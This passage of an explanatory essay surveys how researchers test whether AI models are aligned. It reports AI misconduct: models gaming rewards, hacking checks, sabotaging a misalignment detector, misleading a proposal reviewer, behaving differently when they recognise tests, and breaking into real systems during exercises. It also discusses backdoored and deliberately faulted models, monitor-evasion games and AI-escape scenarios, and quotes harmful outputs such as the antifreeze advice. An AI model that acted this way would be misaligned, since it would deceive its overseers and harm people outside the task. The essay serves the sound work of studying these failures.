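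The size of the improvement depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Additional training on the chatbot's conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to judging friendliness, and weak supervision worked worst on it overall.

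Rewarding a student model for confidence is also a risky remedy when nobody knows the right answers. It helps when the student's own answer is better than the label, as it often was on the language tasks. But if an AI had a mistaken idea of friendliness, the same reward would train it to keep that idea when people tried to correct it.

Calculating a PGR requires correct answers for all three scores. Without them, the student's accuracy is as uncertain as that of any program scored by fallible people. If the supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 70%, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

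*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some kinds of task and under certain assumptions, a strong model outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. People can measure this disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but they then have to trust that the teacher wasn't right all along. If it was, every disagreement would be the student's mistake, so the assumptions have to rule this out.

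Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times while developing them, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later. On the language tasks, they could also raise the PGR by 15 percentage points by using correct answers to decide when to stop training, which they rightly call cheating. They give two further reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's mistakes. The students' earlier training data also probably included human answers to similar questions, whereas nobody has written down answers that are beyond human ability.

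### Faults planted on purpose

In an auditing trial, the answer is known because researchers train a model to have a particular fault. They then ask auditors who don't know what the fault is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early trial in 2025. These early trials used only a handful of specially built models, so it was hard to tell whether a technique that worked on them would work on others.

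*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to users, opposition to the regulation of AI or a secret geopolitical loyalty. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. Anthropic tested an AI agent as the auditor, with 13 different sets of tools. The most effective tools used another model to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Tools for looking inside the network helped mainly with the models that were easier to audit. Some tools produced accurate evidence but helped the agent little, because it ignored the tool, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

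The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training the models more strongly to avoid discovery made auditing harder still. These results are hard to apply to a new AI, because its faults would have arisen by accident and nobody knows which of the planted faults they would resemble.

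Anthropic already relies on such trials to some extent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that Anthropic tested on tasks such as uncovering hidden goals, and that now help to audit its most advanced models. This is a sensible use of them, because an agent that finds a real fault is useful whatever its success rate. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the trials measure how often auditors find planted faults, and nobody has measured how often they find natural ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious natural fault, and that auditors find 80% of planted faults and never report a fault that isn't there. If they also find 80% of natural faults, a clean audit lowers the chance of a fault to 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. If they find only 20% of natural faults, a clean audit lowers it only to 0.40/0.90, or about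 44%.

Auditing trials also cover only faults that someone has already recognised, since someone has to plant them. A trial can show that auditors are good at finding secret loyalties, for example, but not that they would recognise a kind of behaviour as unfriendly if nobody had thought of it.

### What carries over to new cases

Mathematicians have studied when success on one set of cases guarantees success on another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known result in 2010. It concerns a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as acceptable plans and unacceptable ones, by a rule h chosen from a set H of possible rules. Let E_old(h) be the rule's error rate on the kind of cases that people have tested, and E_new(h) its error rate on the kind it will meet in use. The result is

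E_new(h) ≤ E_old(h) + d + λ.

The term d measures how much the old cases differ from the new ones, based on how often rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of the old cases and some fraction of the new ones, and d is the largest gap between those fractions for any pair of rules in H. The term λ is the lowest combined error of any single rule in H, meaning its error rate on the old cases plus its error rate on the new ones. If d is 5%, λ is 3%, and a program errs on 2% of the old cases, then it errs on at most 10% of the new ones.

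Let h* be the best single rule. Whenever h is wrong on a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so E_new(h) is at most E_new(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree on new cases. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d more than the rate at which they disagree on old cases. They can disagree on an old case only if one of them is wrong, so the rate on old cases is at most E_old(h) + E_old(h*). Therefore E_new(h) is at most E_old(h) + d + E_old(h*) + E_new(h*), where the last two terms sum to λ.

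Testers can estimate E_old(h) by scoring the program on old cases. To estimate d, they need a sample of the new cases but no correct answers, because they only have to measure how often rules disagree. But λ includes the error of h* on new cases, which nobody can estimate without correct answers for some of them.

In an extreme example, H contains only two rules, "accept the plans that users like" and "accept the plans that users dislike", and the first is always right about the old plans. The two rules disagree about every plan, old or new, so d is zero. If the first rule is also always right about the new plans, λ is zero. But if the new plans come from a much more persuasive AI, and users like exactly the harmful ones, the first rule is wrong about every new plan. The second rule is wrong about every old plan, so λ is 100%. The testers would see the same scores, plans and user opinions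 in both cases.

Adding rules to H doesn't solve the problem. Suppose H also contains the rule "follow users' liking for old plans and go against it for new ones". In the bad situation this rule makes no mistakes, so λ falls to zero. But it gives the same answer as the first rule for every old plan and the opposite answer for every new one, so d rises to 100%, and the bound again allows the program to be wrong about everything.

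Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound with one term for how far the right answers differ between the old and new cases, and another for how far the cases themselves differ. If friendliness means the same thing in both, the first term is zero. But the second term reaches its maximum when the old and new cases have nothing in common, and the bound then guarantees nothing. This applies to someone who has tested an AI only on plans that people can follow and wants to use it for plans that they can't.

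This is the sceptic's argument in mathematical form, and it is correct, but an upper bound shows only that nobody can guarantee that a program will do well, not that it will do badly. People often have good reason to think that λ is small. Radiologists, for example, know that bones will break next year in much the same way as this year, so a rule that recognises fractures now should still recognise them then. For friendliness, λ would be small if one learnable rule covered both the plans people can judge and the plans they can't. The weak-to-strong results give some support for believing this about ordinary language tasks. For plans beyond human judgement, the belief has to be based on a theory of what the AI has learned.

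### Advancing in small steps

If large differences between old and new cases are the problem, people could try to keep each difference small. They could align an AI slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a slightly more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, where supervision worked well only across small gaps in capability. Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size improved the results considerably. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

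In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a Houdini tries to get past a Guard that tries to detect or stop it. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge hears two opposing debaters and tries to pick the correct answer. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to prevent it.

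Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A Guard rated D points below its opponent wins a game with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), so a Guard 400 points behind has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by how often users of a public website prefer each model's answers.

In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which is a good sign for oversight. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, but the more capable Houdinis were only better at writing flaws that worked, not at hiding them. Even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half of their games against the weakest Guards.

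A chain succeeds only if every overseer in it succeeds, so each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose Guards have a built-in advantage of 400 points in some game, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. By the formula, one step succeeds 50% of the time at overseeing a model 400 points more capable. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chain succeeds 52% of the time. Without the built-in advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 6% of the time.

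For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues calculated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Larger gaps gave lower rates. For comparison, they cite an American rule that a nuclear reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. The games are too artificial for these percentages to serve as forecasts. A model that plays at escaping may not be able to escape, and real debaters might collude against the judge. Wargames also lacks a known answer, since another language model decides whether the AI escaped. But the calculation does show that the process differs from mathematical induction, in which each step is certain and adding steps adds no risk.

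### Automated alignment research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems searched for better methods of weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one. The experiment used two small models and measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 when the student does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97.

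The copies had a criterion at every step because a server gave them the PGR of each idea they tried. Their best method scored 0.97 on the cases they used to choose it. When Anthropic applied it to other tasks, it scored 0.94 on math but only 0.47 on coding, and the second-best method made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production system and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic fairly describes this as an early trial of a single idea, but the drop from 0.97 shows how much a method's success can depend on the cases used to choose it.

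Some of the copies also found ways around the task. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to give that answer. On a coding task, where the student was supposed to predict whether programs worked, another copy ran them to find out. Anthropic noticed this and disqualified the results.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users' opinions, made-up facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training.

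Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests of the behaviour, measuring how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed. A model that improved from 60% to 80%, for example, had closed half the gap. They combined the test results using the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.47 but the geometric mean is 0.34, and a method that achieves nothing on one test scores zero overall. This discourages methods that exploit the quirks of a single test. In a separate check, they disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

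The copies made progress on all ten behaviours. Their top methods also improved results on a test they had never seen, and chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In further trials, an auditing program called Petri tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation, and the trained models nearly always did better than the untrained ones. The variety of tests was important, because the copies' methods did not generalise when they had only one test to improve on.

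Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience of AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the automated methods, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the automated score is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

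In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on Petri's audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri's scores to choose among its attempts, so this result is weaker evidence than the earlier ones, where the choice did not depend on Petri.

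Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, a copy resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases.

This is good evidence that AI can reduce faults that people already know how to measure. The title accurately limits the claim with the word "well-characterized", and Chen and colleagues warn that automated researchers would have no test to improve on for a new or rare kind of failure. Anthropic, announcing the work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". After the first experiment, it had suggested that better weak-to-strong methods might train AI researchers to judge vaguer questions, such as how to plan a research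 project. That would extend the work beyond what people can score, but only if methods chosen on scored tasks also work on unscored ones.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

If AI systems do alignment research that can't be scored automatically, people will have to judge the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how this could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. The research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. People would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system.

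Optimists reply that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and Instagram took a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. The alignment researcher Jan Leike adds in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI can help with the checking. A person may never find a subtle bug in a large program, but can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real if a model points it out.

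Paul Christiano has long held a view of this kind, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has long disputed it. Wentworth argued that the intuition comes from a class of mathematical problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter explained that such cases arise because someone producing a thing can stay within what they understand well, while someone checking it has to deal with whatever they receive.

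Christiano answered that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience, not from mathematics. His side also had a good reply to the example of the program that stops. People who need such a program don't have to judge every program, because they can refuse one whose behaviour they can't predict and ask for a simpler one.

Wentworth's stronger argument concerns people who don't know what to check. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a fusion power generator and never thinks to ask whether the design would also make it easy to build bombs. The design might pass every check the person can think of. He and others later discussed household goods such as keyboards. Buyers can easily see whether a keyboard types, but many never notice that it is slowly hurting their wrists. On this view, people will be able to delegate whatever is easy to check, and problems will come from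 the properties that are hard to check. A commenter who shared Christiano's view objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the claim was only that checking is easier than producing. By the commenter's reasoning, unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator are a reason to build your own only if you would have noticed and avoided them.

The objection is correct, but it makes the optimists' claim less useful. People who must have an aligned AI may do better to check an AI's proposals than to write their own, and still not check well enough to justify switching the AI on. Bowman's participants found it easier to question a chatbot than to learn the subjects of the exams, but were still wrong on 19% of the exam questions where their combined vote was most confident. The students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues also accepted some incorrect ones.

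Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than Wentworth. He argues that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the first critical try, because a serious failure would leave them no second try. A buyer who misjudges a refrigerator can return it, and much of the everyday experience Christiano relies on includes such corrections. Yudkowsky has also argued that no output of a powerful AI would be both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to make the world safe. He has not proved this, and someone who thinks progress will be gradual can reasonably expect many useful results that people can check.

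The reply about refusing unpredictable programs suggests what those results might look like. People could reject any design whose safety they can't establish and ask for one with an argument they can follow. They would then have to recognise a sound argument for friendliness, which may be easier than recognising friendliness itself.

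## How far training and tests reveal a model's character

People who trust an AI because of how its builders made it assume that they can predict the result from the process. Language models are a fair test of this assumption because their builders choose the training data, control the training and can question the finished model as often as they like. In three studies from 2025, models learned things that few people would have guessed from the data or the task.

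### Insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of language models trained to write insecure code. They took finished models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), this set had 6,000 examples, each pairing an ordinary programming request with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

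The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and advised someone fed up with their husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze, though the fine-tuning examples contained nothing like these responses.

The researchers found this by accident. When they asked the model to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40. It then refused to give them a napalm recipe, so a tester who relied on that question would have passed it. But it gave alarming answers to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

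The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 in advance. The 5.9% figure is therefore the better estimate, and it is still far above the baseline.

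Betley's team also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the requests asked for it openly and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned on the original tests. The second comparison matters most here because an inspector who read only the code could not tell the harmful set from the harmless one. The two sets differed in their requests, which changed what the insecure code implied about whoever wrote it.

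Researchers at OpenAI suggested that a model learns to imitate many kinds of personality during its first training on huge amounts of text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice strengthens an immoral one. They also found that more fine-tuning could reverse the change.

Some people doubt that "misaligned" is the right word. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a replication with GPT-4o. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed making kindness mandatory and setting up a global network of empathy centres. GPT-4o would not normally answer like that, but the answer is hardly wicked. "Unfiltered" describes this answer better than it describes the antifreeze example.

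Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with more than a million responses. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the training with a different random seed, which changes the chance details of training. The models completed 240 sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about making the person beg for their life before shooting them.

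After training on insecure code, only two of the 12 open models were significantly worse in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more were significantly worse in only one run. For one of these, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the gap was 0.99 points and not statistically significant with the first seed, but 2.06 points and highly significant with the second, even though the data, method and original model were the same. A description of the process can therefore seem complete but leave out something that affects the result.

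Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is avoidable. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so developers could stop training early and keep, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about the task. But they found the stopping points by testing saved versions of each model for misalignment and comparing them with versions trained on secure code. A developer without such a test would not know when to stop. Choosing better early training data may not help either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which models with four different mixtures of this data all showed the effect after narrow fine-tuning.

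In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training, and from it could predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They made these predictions by measuring the model, not by reading a description of how someone planned to train it.

### Traits hidden in numbers

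*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., July 2025) reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output doesn't refer to the trait. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student picked up the preference for owls, which showed when they asked about its favourite animal. The same thing happened when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started as the same model.

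Nobody reading the data would have foreseen the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that even someone who noticed the behaviour and traced it to the right data would not see how the two were connected.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. It treats a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, and the instruction to love an animal as a shift of that list in a particular direction. The shift slightly changes which digits the teacher produces. A student that learns to reproduce those digits learns roughly the same shift, and so comes to love the animal too. Another kind of model represents animals differently, so the same digits do not give it that preference.

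They found that adding the student's learned shift to an untrained model produced the preference, and that undoing the shift inside the student removed more than half of it. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction barely moved in that direction. Blank and colleagues also measured the shift for 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, it had no effect on the original model's answers, and students did not acquire those preferences. People can therefore forecast what a training process will pass on, but only if they can look inside the model first.

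The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with a prompt that called it Qwen, its real name. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Depending on the system prompt, a tester could have concluded that the student was obsessed with wolves, mildly fond of them or inclined to avoid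 them.

These limits make traits less likely to spread unnoticed whenever one model learns from another. But they are little help in judging a process by its description, because few people would expect the size of a LoRA addition to affect which animals a model prefers. Testers also have to guess which traits to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may become more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's trait can miss.

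People who read the training data, or filter it for suspicious words, see only lists of numbers. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions researchers who recovered a teacher model's trait from the data by using an automated search for prompts.

### Learning to cheat

Developers often train a model by rewarding it when its work passes an automatic check. If the model can pass the check without doing the work, it may learn to do that instead, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a paper on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

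The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on an experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses for its real products. The model learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also cooperated with imagined criminals, wrote private reasoning about hiding its goals, and sabotaged a tool for detecting misalignment when the researchers asked for help with their own study. Ordinary safety training based on human ratings only partly fixed this. Afterwards, the model seemed aligned in conversation but was still misaligned when programming.

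The best remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made things worse, because the model learned to cheat anyway and did so against instructions. Researchers call the remedy inoculation prompting, and Anthropic uses it as a backstop in training Claude. As in the comparison with the security class, the model learned to produce the same bad work either way, but a sentence or two of context changed its behaviour elsewhere.

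Replications support the danger more consistently in some models than in others. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models with up to 120 billion parameters. The models readily learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. In one test, an AI assistant can gain influence by inventing a crime and blaming a human colleague. Among the models that learned about cheating from documents alone, without hints in the prompt, the worst framed the colleague in 65% of trials but gave bad answers to only 2.5% of the questions from Betley's study. In a second run with a different seed, the framing rate was 39%. The researchers also trained baseline models in the same way but with the loopholes closed, and one of these also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

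In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with another Llama model of 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect checks. They combined several tests into one misalignment score. Five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while runs with permission to cheat scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha's team found no measurable benefit from permission in its models. Anthropic has also found that longer training sometimes makes permission less effective.

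Jose and Stastny then tried an alternative to giving permission during the training, and it looked even better. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial articles and other documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. They used 11 evaluations to check whether the model had adopted this belief. Some asked the model directly, some looked for the belief in related tasks, and some tried to argue the model out of it. The trained model expressed the belief more than the original model did in every kind of evaluation.

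When they then let this model learn to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had read no such documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the five earlier runs. If the documents had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of those four runs scoring highest of the nine. The one warning sign was that the documents made the model somewhat worse on one misalignment test before it learned to cheat. But a developer who had checked only whether the model held the intended belief would have approved the process.

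The method did work when Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, a connection the model had not made before. They think it fails when it has to override a connection the model already has, such as the one between cheating and being bad. If they are right, the result of a training step depends on what the model learned long before, and the developer may not know what that was.

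### Clean results on standard tests

Several remedies for emergent misalignment leave it in the model but stop the usual tests from detecting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, each asked 100 times. But when they changed the setting of "Hey I feel bored" from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. By the 3/n rule, 800 answers without a failure limit the failure rate to about 0.4%, but only for questions like those eight, none of which mentioned fish.

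The same happened when they mixed insecure code with good conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test. When the prompt also asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25.0%. The comparison from 2025, training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, was also less harmless than it had looked. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar teaching excuse, though GPT-4o hardly did so at all. Inoculated models sometimes misbehaved under system prompts as innocent as an instruction to be honest. Faults that enter during training can escape standard tests and persist through further training on good examples.

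Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had made the dataset. Even when knowledge of the process can't replace a test, it suggests where to test. The makers of a large commercial model have much more data to consider, and any small group of bad examples in it could have its own trigger.

All these findings came from checking the models that training produced. Developers can now reasonably expect trouble from a model that has learned to cheat, but they could not have known this from the description of the training alone. This roughly fits the critics' premise R1, since people came to understand the process by looking at its products.

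### Karnofsky's four problems

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wished that AI safety were like car safety. Carmakers run crash tests that roughly predict real crashes, and if the tests miss a fault, they can recall the cars after a few accidents. He gave four reasons why AI may be different.

He named the first after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. If developers change their training and then catch fewer deceptions, the AI may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

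The King Lear problem is that an AI may behave well while people can modify it or switch it off, but behave differently once it has power. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. Testers can't safely give an AI real control of the world to see what happens. Karnofsky calls this perhaps the most inconvenient kind of distribution shift, since the AI may change its behaviour precisely because the situation has changed.

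The other two problems concern AIs that do not exist yet. The first is that researchers can study only weaker systems, like doctors who can experiment only on mice. The second is that nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people, which Karnofsky compares to first contact with extraterrestrials. The first problem has eased since Karnofsky described it. He complained then that few systems deceived their supervisors well enough to be worth studying, and the models in the reward-hacking studies are the kind he wanted. But Golechha and colleagues admit that alignment researchers don't know what the dangerous future model will look like, whereas biologists know which animal they want to learn about.

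He also borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please and some want to steal. The child can set any interviews or trials, but the candidates who want to steal understand them better than the child does. The analogy fits the problem of testing an AI more capable than its testers, but it may be too pessimistic about today's models, whose developers can rerun them from any point, edit their inputs and read much of their reasoning.

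### When a model recognises a test

To behave well only during tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. Language models often can, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as common in the most capable models and provides a benchmark that measures how reliably each model recognises tests. The benchmark also measures how easily models recognise each test, so that testers can replace the obvious ones.

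A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it believes it is being tested, and otherwise misbehaves with probability p. It recognises a fraction r of tests and mistakes a fraction q of real situations for tests. Its failure rate is then (1 − r)p in tests and (1 − q)p in use, so the rate in use is (1 − q)/(1 − r) times the rate in tests. If r is 90% and q is 10%, this ratio is nine, and 10,000 clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate in use at 0.27% instead of 0.03%. If r is 100%, clean trials set no limit on the failure rate in use.

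A model's suspicion that it is being tested can harm the test only if the model can tell the two settings apart. If it suspects a test equally often in both, r equals q and the two failure rates are the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the ability to tell them apart in six models, using a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity. The probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 in every model. This is the same kind of score that Wu and Zhang reported for their faces, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

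Models that can recognise a test do not always behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point under different conditions of observation. It cites another in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. For many current models, then, p may hardly depend on whether they suspect a test, and ordinary test results remain informative. Testers still have to establish this for each new model by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, where nobody scores every answer.

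### Four incidents at Anthropic

A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also be dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

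Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this as what the model believed, and later regretted doing so. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding events, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic edited the record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

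Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do if the situation were real. Anthropic describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

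The company also searched the training for a cause, but found no single root cause even with access to the data, the training environments and the records of earlier models. Biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced it, which may explain why newer models do better. If a company with full access to its own process cannot trace a known fault to its source, outsiders who know the process only from a published summary have little chance of predicting faults.

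The incidents do not show that Claude is the kind of schemer Karnofsky describes. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But Anthropic was assessing its own product. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

### Reading what is inside

If behaviour can mislead, testers might look at the internal activity that produces it, which is the aim of interpretability research. Karnofsky hoped this research would let people detect deception directly. He allowed that an advanced AI might arrange its own internals to mislead them, but thought this much harder than behaving deceptively. If the research succeeded, the system would be less opaque and people could rely less on trust in the process that built it.

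The best evidence for these methods comes from traits that researchers planted. Blank and colleagues knew which animal each student should prefer, so they could check that adding or removing a direction had the predicted effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the acquired trait from the changes in the student's weights, without seeing the data it learned from. Misaligned answers also seem to involve similar parts of separately trained models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, components that pass information between words, by how much they contributed to misaligned answers. Three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model, so a developer might learn to watch those places.

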